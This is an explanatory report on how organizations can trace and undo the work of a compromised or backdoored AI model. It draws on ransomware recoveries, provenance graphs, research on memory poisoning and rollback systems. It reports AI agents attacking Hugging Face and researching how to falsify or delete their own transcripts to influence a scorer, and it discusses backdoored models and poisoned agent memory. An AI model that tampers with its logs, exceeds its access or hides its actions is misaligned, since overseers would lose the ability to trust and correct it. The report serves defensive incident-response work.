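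The criminals who attacked Ireland's health service gave it the decryption key for free six days later, which few victims get, but recovery still took four months. SC Media reports that by September 21 staff had decrypted every server and restored 1,075 of 1,087 applications. The attack had affected more than 80 percent of the service's IT, across 4,000 locations. The Stack notes that the service's only documented plan for recovering from such an attack covered Active Directory. Even a perfect record of everything a compromised model changed would therefore leave a lot of work, because people would still have to repair each system, check it and reconnect it in a sensible order.

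The service had also missed a warning. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, records that a Dublin hospital noticed malicious activity and alerted the health service on May 12, two days before the ransomware ran. The British Library missed a warning too. Its monitoring system blocked suspicious activity early on October 26, two days before the attack. Staff examined the logs, saw nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked the account. As with OpenAI's first alert in June 2026, closing the case early made the recovery much larger.

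The British Library was held up more by a lack of working systems than by lost data. The attackers had encrypted its onsite backups, but by December it had found good copies of its digital collections elsewhere. It had nowhere to restore them because the attackers had also destroyed many of its servers. Although the library had bought new equipment before the attack, it did not expect to finish the basic infrastructure until mid-April 2024. Much of the old software could not be restored at all, because the vendor no longer supported it or it would not run on secure modern servers. The library called this reliance on old systems the main reason recovery would take so long.

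The British Library had planned for a recovery of 18 months. In November 2025, just over two years after the attack, its *Restoring our services* (2025) described the rebuilding as still a huge task. Readers did not regain access to electronic publications deposited before the attack until April 9, 2026, according to the library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026), and the UK Web Archive was still unavailable then. Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) puts the cost of recovery at £7 million or more, over ten times the ransom demand, though Databarracks sells recovery services and some of the money went on improvements the library already wanted. The library's finance and payroll systems ran on outside cloud services and kept working throughout.

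A company could create the same difficulty for itself with an AI agent. If the agent has spent six months writing scripts and settings that no employee understands, the company can copy the resulting system but cannot recreate it. A clean rebuild would then require redesigning parts of the system, as it did for the library.

Jaguar Land Rover recovered in stages, starting with the systems that later stages depended on. It first restored the systems for paying suppliers and distributing parts, then restarted engine and battery production, and then the first vehicle lines. Suppliers with no income might have gone out of business before they could deliver parts to a fully restored factory.

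On March 11, 2026, attackers wiped thousands of Stryker's devices without ransomware, by using the company's own Microsoft device-management system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attackers claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, MassDevice reports. Stryker said the next day in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that there was no sign of malware and that the damage seemed limited to its internal Microsoft environment. Most sites and critical production lines were running again by March 26, according to Reuters' *Stryker says manufacturing mostly restored after cyberattack* (2026), and the company declared itself fully operational on April 9. An AI agent that misused its administrator rights could do damage in much the same way, leaving no foreign program to find. Stryker probably recovered quickly because wiped laptops are easy to recognize and reinstall from a standard image. Recovery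 would have taken longer if the attackers had quietly altered settings instead.

### When the trusted software was the problem

In most of these cases outsiders broke in, but with a compromised model the harm comes from something the organization chose to install, as happened to SolarWinds' customers in 2020.

Customers began receiving the backdoored monitoring software in March 2020, and the security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor in December, so the suspect period was about nine months. Roughly 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. US officials found that the intruders went on to compromise only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, but the other customers still had to check whether they had been compromised.

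Official guidance predicted that evicting the intruders would require several days offline. Brandon Wales, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency, told MIT Technology Review in March 2021 that the longer-term recovery could take 12 to 18 months because the intruders had been inside for so long. His forecast covered both cleaning the networks and securing them for the future. It is still the closest thing to an official estimate of how long it takes to recover from a backdoor in trusted software, and is several times longer than most of the ransomware recoveries in the table.

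IBM's data show the same pattern, though less strongly. Breaches that began with a supplier took an average of 267 days to identify and contain, the longest of any type and 26 days more than the overall mean. Breaches by malicious insiders were second at 260 days. A misaligned agent would resemble an insider in many ways, since it has legitimate access and its colleagues expect to see it at work. For supplier breaches, most of the extra time was spent noticing the breach, while containment took 71 days, compared with 60 overall.

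CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how long recovery can take when the rest of the system can be trusted. On July 19, 2024, the security company sent its customers a defective file that made Windows computers crash as they started. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. CrowdStrike said that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors (the copies of its software on customers' machines) were back online by July 25, and about 99 percent by July 29. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

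CrowdStrike knew within hours that the remedy was to delete one file. But many machines crashed before they could download a correction, so a technician had to start each one in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, the technician first needed its 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers manually. If each took 15 minutes, that would be 10,000 hours of work, or 50 hours for 200 technicians working without a break. Once the computers came back, Delta also had to work out where its crews were. It canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

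An organization that uses a compromised model through a supplier's online service avoids this problem, because the supplier can withdraw the model centrally. But if the agent has changed settings on thousands of laptops, the organization may be closer to Delta's position. It can push out corrections remotely only if it still trusts the management system, which the agent may also have been administering.

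### What carries over to a compromised model

The reasons for keeping backups out of an intruder's reach apply at least as strongly to an agent with administrator's rights. The backups also need to go back further, to before the suspect period.

Ransomware victims decide which systems to restore first based on what the business needs and what those systems depend on. The same approach applies after an AI model is compromised, with one addition. If an agent has been managing logs, backups and software builds, those have to be restored early, because staff will use them to check everything else. This may delay the first customer-facing service, but staff won't have to verify that service twice.

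Practice runs should help about as much as they do with ransomware, mainly by removing delays over who decides and how to restore. In Veeam's 2025 survey, 98 percent of organizations had a ransomware playbook, but only 44 percent had included backup checks and only 30 percent a chain of command. A plan that covers only the first day is not enough. The British Library invoked its crisis plan within two hours, and Databarracks reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre credited the plan with a swift response. But the plan did little for the two years of rebuilding that followed. One of the lessons Databarracks draws from the library's review is to rehearse for the loss of every system.

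The ransomware figures are too short in one respect, because victims usually learn of the attack soon after the intruders arrive. The British Library's attackers had probably been inside for about three days and Ireland's for eight weeks, so an earlier clean point existed even where the backups did not survive. A compromised model may work for many months before anyone suspects it, and the company must then either discard that work or review it. Data breaches are a better comparison here because the thieves try to stay hidden. In IBM's 2025 study, organizations took an average of 181 days to identify a breach and another 60 to contain it. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports a combined mean of 247 days from IBM's next edition.

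Ransomware damage is also easy to see, since encrypted files don't open. Damage from a compromised model can be harder to find, because code with a subtle flaw still runs and an altered record looks like any other. Most ransomware victims don't have to review such work. If the same people have to do both the review and the infrastructure recovery, the review time adds to the infrastructure times in the table. In the earlier example of 6,000 code changes and 15 engineers, the review would add 25 working days.

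In Sophos' 2026 survey, 48 percent of organizations with encrypted data paid the ransom. A company with a compromised model doesn't have that option, because nobody can sell it a reliable list of what the model altered. Being unable to pay lengthens the estimate only slightly, because Ireland's health service took a long time to recover even with the decryption key.

Other differences from ransomware shorten recovery. A compromised model doesn't necessarily stop anything from working, so the company can replace systems one at a time while the business runs. The company usually still has working servers, whereas the British Library had to rebuild its infrastructure before it could restore its data. There may be no outage, or a much shorter one than after ransomware. Recovery time as defined here could still be long, because managers can easily postpone repairs to systems that appear to work.

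Stopping the model should also be faster than removing a criminal gang, because the company issued the model's credentials and can revoke them. That saves days at most, and it may save no time at all, as shown by OpenAI's ten-day search for the last copy of its model.

Organizations could save the most time by finding that the compromised model did nothing harmful. A ransomware victim knows that the attack happened, but fewer than one in a hundred SolarWinds customers with the backdoor suffered a deeper intrusion. No comparable figure exists for backdoored models. If harm turned out to be similarly rare, most organizations with logs good enough to prove their model did none could finish recovering in weeks.

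## How do you find everything the model touched?

To show that a compromised model did little harm, a company has to know what each of the model's runs did and what others later made from the results. Responders can trace this with a *dependency map*, a graph of which artifacts came from or rely on which others. The agent's own output is easier to trace than what was later made from it. People edit the agent's files, build systems package them, and other agents read its notes, so the harm can spread to artifacts the compromised model never touched.

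### Building the map

The company needs to give each agent run its own identity before anything goes wrong. If 40 runs a day share one service account, the logs show only that the account changed a file. Investigators who later learn that three runs met the trigger cannot tell which changes those three made. They also need to know which version of the agent each run used. Matsuoka advises investigators to take digests of the prompts, tools, settings and memory databases as well as the model, because comparing weights alone can miss changes to the others.

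The company then logs what each run reads and writes. The reads show what may have influenced the run and which passwords it could have seen. For messages between agents, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the fields worth keeping, including the sender, the receiver, the task delegated, the evidence cited and whether anyone verified it.

Agents should not keep these logs themselves. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents must send every message and outside action through a separate program on their machine. That program checks permissions and writes a journal, so the record does not depend on what the agents report.

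The graph comes from the journals. Every run and every version of an artifact is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Arrows go from each file a run reads to that run, and from the run to each file it writes. Timing also matters, because a run that read a settings file at nine is unaffected by a compromised agent's change to that file at ten. Zhan and colleagues therefore mark a node as *tainted*, meaning possibly influenced by something bad, only if it used a source after that source became tainted.

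Finally, investigators mark the compromised runs and follow the arrows until they find nothing new.

### A worked example

A compromised run, R1, writes a file A and a support ticket B. A person edits A into C, the build system turns C into a program D, and the company deploys D as a service E. Meanwhile another agent summarizes the ticket into a memory entry M. A later run, R2, reads M and writes a file F.

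> R1 → A → C → D → E
>
> R1 → B → M → R2 → F

To keep the graph small, the person's edit, the build and the summary are arrows here. A full graph would show each as a node.

The suspect items form a *closure*, the smallest set that contains the starting point and everything the arrows lead to from any member:

> S₀ = {R1}
>
> Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ plus every node that an arrow reaches directly from Sₙ

The first pass adds A and B, the second adds C and M, the third adds D and R2, and the fourth adds E and F. A fifth pass adds nothing, so the search stops. The closure is R1 plus these eight items. The compromised run wrote only two of the eight, and R2 may have used a sound model.

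Now suppose the summary has no record of its source. The arrow from B to M is missing, so the search stops after finding A, B, C, D and E. It misses M, R2 and F, and nothing looks wrong because F appears to be ordinary work by a healthy agent.

For the company with the backdoored agent, the starting set at first includes every run in six months. The company then can't use the map to clear any of the agent's own work, but it can use it to find which of the employees' work derives from the agent's and which doesn't. If a search for the trigger cuts the starting set to three runs, the map becomes much more useful.

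### Where the method comes from

Security researchers first used such graphs to work backwards. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) presented BackTracker, a tool that starts from one sign of trouble, such as a suspicious file, and finds the files and running programs that could have affected it. King and Chen tested it on real attacks against honeypots, computers they had set up for intruders to find, and in each case it highlighted how the intruder got in. Responders to a compromised model may need to trace in both directions, from a strange file back to the run responsible, then forward from that run to whatever else it influenced.

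Working backwards is harder with agents because their logs are coarse. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research assistant that produced a false report. Its log showed that the knowledge base was probably at fault, but not which function had fetched the bad document. The source code contained 1,895 calls that might have let the document in. The log ruled out only 377 of these, and checking the other 1,518 by hand would have taken hours. The paper's tool, Origin, groups the calls by the kind of source they draw on. Analysts using it found the right call in all eight incidents in the study, with 64 to 94 percent less to inspect. However, Origin only covers applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, which excludes agents that decide their own next step, like the one in the running example.

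The other ancestor is the information-flow label, which Dorothy Denning put on a mathematical footing in the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label naming its sources, and anything computed from several pieces carries all their labels:

> label(result) = label(input 1) ∪ label(input 2) ∪ …

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) applies this rule to agents and requires a summary to inherit the labels of everything it summarizes. In the worked example, M would carry the label R1, so a search for R1 would find M without following any arrows. The labels are in effect a closure that the system works out in advance. Maloyan and Namiot have built only part of their design and have not yet measured how well it resists attacks.

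Keeping complete records used to take a lot of computing time and storage. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2011) describes a system that logged detailed dependencies across a whole Linux computer. It made programs take 35 to 127 percent longer and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, which would be 0.7 to 27 terabytes per machine over six months. Recording only an agent's runs, files and messages takes much less time and storage because there are far fewer events. Ouyang and Hou (2026) found in *MemLineage* that tracking the ancestry of an agent's memories added less than a millisecond per operation, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

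### How agents lose track of sources

An ordinary log of an agent's tool calls contains the nodes of the graph and their times, but not the arrows between them. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that investigators therefore have to rely on order, assuming that whatever an agent read before acting influenced the action. This assumption can be wrong because an agent may look up one fact and act on another, or act on something that reached it without a logged lookup. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) avoids the assumption by recording which earlier call or user message supplied each value in a tool call. If it can't identify the source, it treats the value as hostile.

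Memory makes the search harder. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), material derived from a single item can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, stored lessons and shared databases. Many agents also condense their experience into short notes, which can lose any sign that their content came from an untrusted page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the platform record the source outside the note's text, where rewording cannot remove it.

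The record of where text came from can also be lost during *compaction*, when an agent that has filled its working memory replaces the conversation with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested this step in nine open-source coding agents. In five of them, outside text appeared in the summary as the user's own instruction in 87 to 100 percent of trials. This never happened in the other four, which keep the origin of each message in a separate data field. A check that compared the summary with the user's real messages caught 77 percent of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2 percent of legitimate content. The separate field is the better remedy, but it has to be in place before the incident because what the summary left out can't be recovered from the summary alone.

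Labels can fail even when every item has one. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) simulated a memory that trusts each statement according to its source. Four statements from a trusted source established a fact, and an attacker then added up to 50 false ones through an untrusted channel. The attack never succeeded in 400 trials at each level. When the same false statements passed through a trusted tool and took on its label, the attack always succeeded. It failed again when the simulated label traced the content to its real origin. Singh calls this tracing the hard part and did not build it in a working system. The same failure could easily happen in a company whose ticketing system counts as a trusted source, because everything a compromised agent wrote there would look trustworthy to the next reader.

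Ouyang and Hou built a memory that records ancestry. Each entry carries its writer's signature and a list of its parent entries, with a weight for how strongly each parent seems to have influenced it. The signature alone would not be enough, because an agent that summarizes a poisoned page still gives the summary a valid signature. An entry inherits its ancestor's untrusted label if every weight along the chain between them is above a threshold.

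Choosing the threshold is difficult because influence gets harder to recognize with each rewording. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the weight was 0.9 at the first step and fell by 30 percent at each further step, to about 0.22 at the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first four steps and miss the fifth. They concluded that a system allowing five steps should set the threshold at 0.10 or lower, but a lower threshold also marks more entries that the bad source barely influenced.

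Investigators can try to restore missing arrows afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, an auditing program that reads an agent's logs. It looks for passages that have the same meaning in different words, and tracks the sources of stored notes across sessions. If it finds no copied content, it assesses whether the agent would have taken the same action without the suspect text. On 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5 percent of the real flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1 percent of the flows it reported were real. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for an earlier label-based method. If it performed as well on a company's logs, it would miss 65 of every 1,000 real flows, so investigators could use it to direct a search but not to declare the rest of the system clean.

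Most of these systems were designed for a trustworthy model that reads bad input. Ouyang and Hou assume that the weights are trustworthy, and Zhan and colleagues assume that agents do not adapt to evade the controls. NeuroTaint relies partly on the agent's written reasoning, which might be misleading if the model is misaligned. When the model itself is under suspicion, investigators should rely on records that other software made and treat the model's account of its own sources as suspect. They should also use a different model for any step that needs one, such as judging which memory influenced which.

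### Recovering from the marked set

Two systems from 2026 show how responders can use a closure. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which one agent sends instructions, another writes code, and an attacker alters the message between them. If the resulting program breaks the rules, the system marks the program and the messages that contributed to it. If it cannot identify those messages, it marks every untrusted message the coding agent had access to. It then also marks everything the logs record as derived from the marked items.

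The next attempt starts from a fresh context containing the original task, the rules, the category of the violation and only those claims from the message that match the company's own trusted records. This helps when the map is incomplete, because a leftover that isn't marked on it stays out of the new context unless someone deliberately adds it. Xu and colleagues found that retrying in the old context often failed to remove the attacker's influence, while deleting the whole message could remove information the task needed.

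Zhan and colleagues tested containment while the agents were still running. In one experiment, an assistant in a smart home read a device schedule with a wrong entry. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, 15 of 81 tasks were tainted, and 13 more tainted lamp commands would follow if nobody intervened. Blocking the schedule at that point prevented none of them, since the assistant had already read it. Cutting off every device stopped all 13 but also stopped an unrelated automation program. Following the graph stopped all 13 and left the automation running.

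In the main tests, graph-based containment preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than the cruder methods that also stopped every leak. The advantage would probably be smaller for a model that had been deployed for six months. In these tests, the alert identified the faulty output within seconds or minutes, so most of the work was still unconnected to it.

### How widely to mark

A cautious rule soon flags nearly everything. Agents often receive dozens of documents and memories before a task, and Zhan and colleagues count all of them as influences unless the agent declares which it used. In the smart home, one bad schedule entry tainted every later reply because each reply drew on the same conversation memory. A company whose agents have shared a memory for six months could find that almost every recent session descends from a compromised one, which is roughly what it would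 have assumed without a map. Letting agents declare their inputs would narrow the set, but a misaligned model could leave some out.

Wide marking gives people more to check. If the map added 2,000 changes that employees had made on top of the agent's code, the 25-day review in the earlier example would take about eight days longer. Wide marking can also lose correct information. When Singh limited the weight the memory gave to a low-ranked channel, true corrections arriving through that channel also lost their effect, and accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent.

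Marking only a narrow set of entries for cleanup can miss harmful ones. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 bad entries in an agent's memory and compared ways of cleaning it. It scored each method from 0 to 1, with doing nothing and deleting the entire memory both scoring 0. A set of detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries were plausible false statements in ordinary wording. Records of where each entry came from helped more than anything else measured. However, apart from deleting the entire memory, no automatic method removed a harmful instruction embedded in an otherwise true entry from a trusted source. Those entries went to a person for review.

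*SCOPE-DT* (2026) measures the trade-off by simulating 4,644 cases for each method of deciding when to restore agents' normal permissions. Suspending everything never restored permissions too early, but it kept them suspended for an average of 29 seconds longer than necessary. Following the dependency arrows cut the average delay to 9 seconds but restored permissions too early in almost 10 percent of cases. The paper's own method cut the delay to 4 seconds and restored permissions too early in just under 1 percent of cases. Simulated delays of a few seconds are little guide to a recovery that takes weeks, but the results suggest that a company can reduce both errors at once with better information about dependencies.

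A company can set different boundaries for different purposes. It can mark broadly for steps that take little effort or are easy to reverse, such as quarantining memories or replacing passwords, and require stronger evidence before it deletes anything. *MemAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to find poisoned memories after an incident, warns that such audits can remove useful memories by mistake. If the company has only quarantined those memories, it can restore them.

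*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends a written report for each deletion, listing which stores and descendants the team checked, what it found there, and which places it could not reach. The list of unreached places is easy to omit but probably the most valuable part, because with it the next team will know where to look if the problem returns.

### Records for agent-written code

Code is better documented than most of what an agent produces, because programmers already keep its history. Several kinds of record each preserve different arrows in the worked example.

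| Record | Arrow it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commit label | R1 → A | Often optional, so its absence proves nothing |
| Line-by-line attribution | A → C | Later edits blur who wrote what |
| Signed build record | C → D | Worthless if the agent controlled the build system |
| Deployment log | D → E | Shows where the program ran, not who wrote it |
| Bill of materials | D → other products that include it | Lists components, not their authors |

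A *commit* is a saved set of changes in Git, the system most programmers use to track code. It stores an author's name, and its message can include a line naming an AI agent as co-author. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, add this label by default, but users can turn it off. A developer who copies code from a chat window and commits it leaves no label. A useful label would also name the run and the model version, because "written with AI" does not distinguish the compromised model from its replacement.

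Attribution formats are more precise. Agent Trace, a draft standard from the coding-tool company Cursor, records which lines a person wrote and which a model wrote, and can link them to the conversation that produced them. This matters most for a file like C, where a person has edited an agent's work, because labeling the whole file as either human-written or model-written would be misleading.

A *signed build record* links a program to its source code through a statement, signed by the build system, that names the source version used and the digest of the program produced. A *software bill of materials* lists the components inside a product, so the company can find every product that contains D. In the running example, the agent also ran the automated builds, so it could have signed false records. The company would have to rebuild a sample of programs on a separate system and compare the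 digests, which works only if repeated builds give identical results.

Unlabeled agent-written code is hard to measure because an agent's commit without a label looks like a person's. Counting labels in public repositories therefore gives only a minimum for the total amount of agent-written code. A company can measure its own unlabeled code more easily by comparing the agent's session logs with the repository to see how much of the agent's code arrived in commits with no label. The supplier's usage records offer another check, since they show when the model was active and the agent normally can't access them.

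Labels are also easier to enforce when agents work more independently. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) distinguish six levels of autonomy for coding agents in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*. At the lower levels, a person accepts each suggestion, and the code is usually committed under that person's name. At the fifth level, the agent submits finished changes itself. The company can then give the agent its own account and reject changes that arrive any other way, so nobody has to remember to add a label.

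### How Hugging Face rebuilt the record

Hugging Face had to reconstruct a map of what the agents had touched after the event. Its most useful log came from the agents' base, a rented code sandbox belonging to someone else. The company retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it matched these logs with records from its own servers to establish what each command had done.

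The result was a list of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, one person would have needed about 37 working days to read them all, and a team of ten would have needed nearly four days. Hugging Face instead used AI agents, which took only hours to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their suppliers' online services. The analysis meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the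 company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

A company with a compromised model has another reason to follow that advice. Other models from the same supplier may share the fault, so they should not be used to judge which of the compromised model's actions were harmless.

The list covers only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and investigators kept finding more. METR staff pointed out gaps in the transcripts OpenAI had given them and returned to the company in mid-August to examine a fuller set, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The team used about $400,000 in computing credits on analysis and experiments. On September 25, more than ten weeks after the intrusion ended, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported many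 previously unknown actions, using only public evidence.

### Altered and missing logs

A compromised model may also tamper with the record. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly expected an automatic scorer to check how they had solved the test. Swarm traces found attempts by agents to remove traces of their work elsewhere. An agent that expects its log to lower its score has enough reason to change it, even if it isn't plotting against its operator.

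Logs therefore need the same protection as backups. The logging system should accept new entries from the agent's machines but give the agent no way to change or delete old ones. Ouyang and Hou add a safeguard by combining the digests of all entries into a single digest. Changing any old entry changes the combined digest, so an auditor with an earlier copy of it can detect the alteration. But the method cannot restore the original entry or reveal an action that was never logged.

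Routine deletion of logs may be a bigger problem than tampering. Amazon's cloud service, for example, shows customers only the last 90 days of account activity unless they have arranged to store it for longer. If the agent worked for 180 days, the company would have no such record of the first 90 days and would have to suspect everything the agent could have changed in that time.

Missing logs can greatly lengthen recovery. Suppose the 6,000 code changes are spread evenly over the six months, and good logs would let the company clear 80 percent of them without a review. With logs for the whole period, 1,200 changes remain, which would take the 15 engineers five working days to review. With logs for only the last 90 days, they would have to review all 3,000 older changes and 600 newer ones, which would take 15 working days, ten more than with full logs.

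## Which of the agent's actions can be undone automatically?

Once investigators have a list of suspect actions, software can undo some of them with little human help. This works best for files, programs and database records whose earlier state was saved. Payments can only be offset, and nothing can undo a message that someone has read. Several fast rollback tools for agents appeared in 2026, but most are for recent mistakes by a cooperative agent and help much less with six months of work by a model nobody trusts.

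### Four classes of action

| Class | Examples | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable from a snapshot | Edited or deleted files, running programs | Put back a saved copy | Later work in the same place is lost |
| Reversible by an inverse operation | A changed database record, a new account, a granted permission | Perform the opposite operation | Whatever people did while the change was in force |
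| Only compensable | Payments, orders, bookings | Refund, cancel or return | Fees, delays and a record of both transactions |
| Irreversible | Disclosed data, messages that people have read | Limit the harm | The whole effect |

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on preparation and timing. Vanlightly points out that deleting a cloud server with live customer data may be permanent if nobody made a snapshot or backup. A company can delete an email that is still in a queue, but once the recipient has read it, the company can only send a correction.

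Course notes from the University of Washington give two examples of compensation: canceling orders after the 2010 Flash Crash (a brief collapse in US share prices) and offering free credit monitoring after a data breach. Credit monitoring doesn't recover the disclosed data, but it may reduce the harm. Passwords differ from other disclosed secrets because staff can replace them.

A single task often includes actions from several classes. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report and leave the database changed. A rollback therefore has to cover both, or the company's records may contradict each other.

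### Snapshots and checkpoints

A *snapshot*, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Copying everything each time would be slow, so many systems save only what has changed. After each snapshot, the existing files become read-only and changes go into a separate layer. To roll back, the system discards that layer.

Files are only part of the state, because a running program also keeps information in memory. If staff restore the files but leave the program running, it will keep relying on contents that are no longer on the disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves files and memory together. During a rollback, it restores the files before letting the program resume.

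They tested it on coding agents that repair software bugs by trying many possible fixes and undoing the ones that fail. Each step changed about 12 percent of the program's memory and 0.005 percent of the files on average. Saving the changes took about 11 milliseconds, which fit within the time the agent spent waiting for its model, and a rollback took about 2 milliseconds. Managing snapshots took 1 to 2 percent of the total time, compared with 39 to 51 percent for the alternatives tested.

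Low-overhead snapshots help a company facing weeks of recovery because it can take one after every action and later choose exactly where to return to. Being able to roll back in two milliseconds makes no practical difference over that timescale. DeltaBox doesn't cover changes to outside services.

Rollback also helps agents finish their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. It restores the workspace files and the conversation, then adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, the agent succeeded 87.8 percent of the time with rewinding and 62.2 percent without it. In a separate test on 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30 percent, while continuing without it rescued 8 percent.

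A partial rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9 percent, well below the rate with no rollback. The agent was presumably working from a history that no longer matched its files.

The large gain came on tasks that the team itself had adapted, where a checker showed the agent which requirement it had failed. On an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 percent. A company with a backdoored model has no such checker to identify the model's bad changes.

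It also has to choose how far back to go. Going back too far loses finished work, while not going far enough leaves the cause in place (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*). Their system looks for the latest checkpoint that removes the cause, and it raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. Under the same rule, the company in the running example would go back to the six-month-old clean point.

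### Holding actions back

Stopping an action before it takes effect is easier than undoing it. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a *staging* system that treats a whole task as one unit. The agent's reversible changes go into a shadow copy, and its outward actions, such as messages and payments, wait in an outbox. Software checks the complete sequence of actions before making the changes permanent and releasing the outbox.

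Checking an agent's steps as a sequence can reveal problems that no single step would show. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to email suppliers, but not to email customer records to suppliers. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites evidence that staging reduces irreversible mistakes.

Staging can't undo an action after it is released, and a backdoored model's harmful payment may look ordinary enough to pass the check. If the company held every payment for a day, it could cancel the last day's payments when it learned of the backdoor, but those would be less than 1 percent of six months' payments. Staging is therefore most useful when someone notices the problem quickly.

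### Sagas

Some work can't wait in an outbox because later steps need the results of earlier ones. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for such cases in *Sagas* (1987), originally for long-running database jobs. They divided a job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action, C. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse:

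> T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an agent reserves an item for a customer and charges their card, but then fails to book a courier. The system refunds the card and then releases the item, working in reverse order because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. This doesn't restore everything, since the customer's statement still shows the charge and the refund, and the shop may have turned away another buyer in the meantime.

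Planarian combines this method with snapshots. A separate program sits between the agent and the database. For each change, it saves the old values, makes the change and records the affected rows. The database performs all three steps or none of them. The program rejects requests that it can't reverse. During a rollback, the program undoes the database changes in reverse order, and Planarian restores the local files and programs.

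Guo and colleagues tested this on 50 database tasks, taking a snapshot after every request and rolling back both the database and the local files. This added 3 percent to the completion time, and between 1 and 3 percent in their tests on system administration and software configuration. When they let agents roll back while playing three video games, scores were 1.4 times as high in two games and 15 times as high in the third.

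The prototype only reverses database changes, and other services would need their own rules. It also assumes nobody else changes the agent's part of the service, which is true of a video game but seldom of a company database. Suppose an agent raises a price from $100 to $120 and an employee later changes it to $115. Restoring the saved value of $100 would overwrite the employee's change. A safer system would restore the old value only if the price was still $120, and would otherwise ask a person to resolve the conflict.

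### Selective undo

Snapshots and sagas undo everything done after a chosen point. *Selective undo* is meant to remove only the bad actions and their effects, and to keep the legitimate work that came later. It uses a marked set, like the closure described earlier, to identify what to remove.

*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that recovers files after an intrusion. Taser logs file operations on a separate machine and marks those that the intrusion may have influenced. It leaves unaffected files alone and restores each affected file by starting from an old snapshot and replaying only the legitimate changes.

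Taser was tested on a server running a photo-sharing site, using four attacks and two administrator errors. Restoring a snapshot from just before each incident would have reversed 633 to 1,877 legitimate operations if done a day later, and 2,557 to 5,338 if done a week later. With the most suitable marking rule for each case, Taser reversed no legitimate operations after a week and missed two of the attackers' changes across the six cases.

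These results depended on human judgment. No marking rule was best in every case, and administrators had to list shared files, such as login records, that Taser should ignore when tracing influence. People also had to resolve conflicts when a legitimate edit followed a bad one in the same file. In one test, an attacker deleted transactions from a database that customers kept using. Taser restored the database to its state before the deletion but could not recover the legitimate transactions made afterwards.

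Retro, the system described in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, restores whatever the bad action changed and also reruns later programs whose inputs are now different. If their outputs change too, it reruns the programs that used those outputs. It skips a program when the difference doesn't affect it. For example, if an attacker added an account to the password file, Retro doesn't need to rerun Alice's login, because her entry was the same.

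Retro recovered from six of ten test attacks without human input. In two others, a user had to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, the user had to redo some work by hand. Retro's slowdown of 35 to 127 percent is large for everyday use, although dedicating a spare processor core to Retro eliminated it for a conference website. Retro deletes its oldest logs to make room for new ones, so storage limits how far back it can undo changes.

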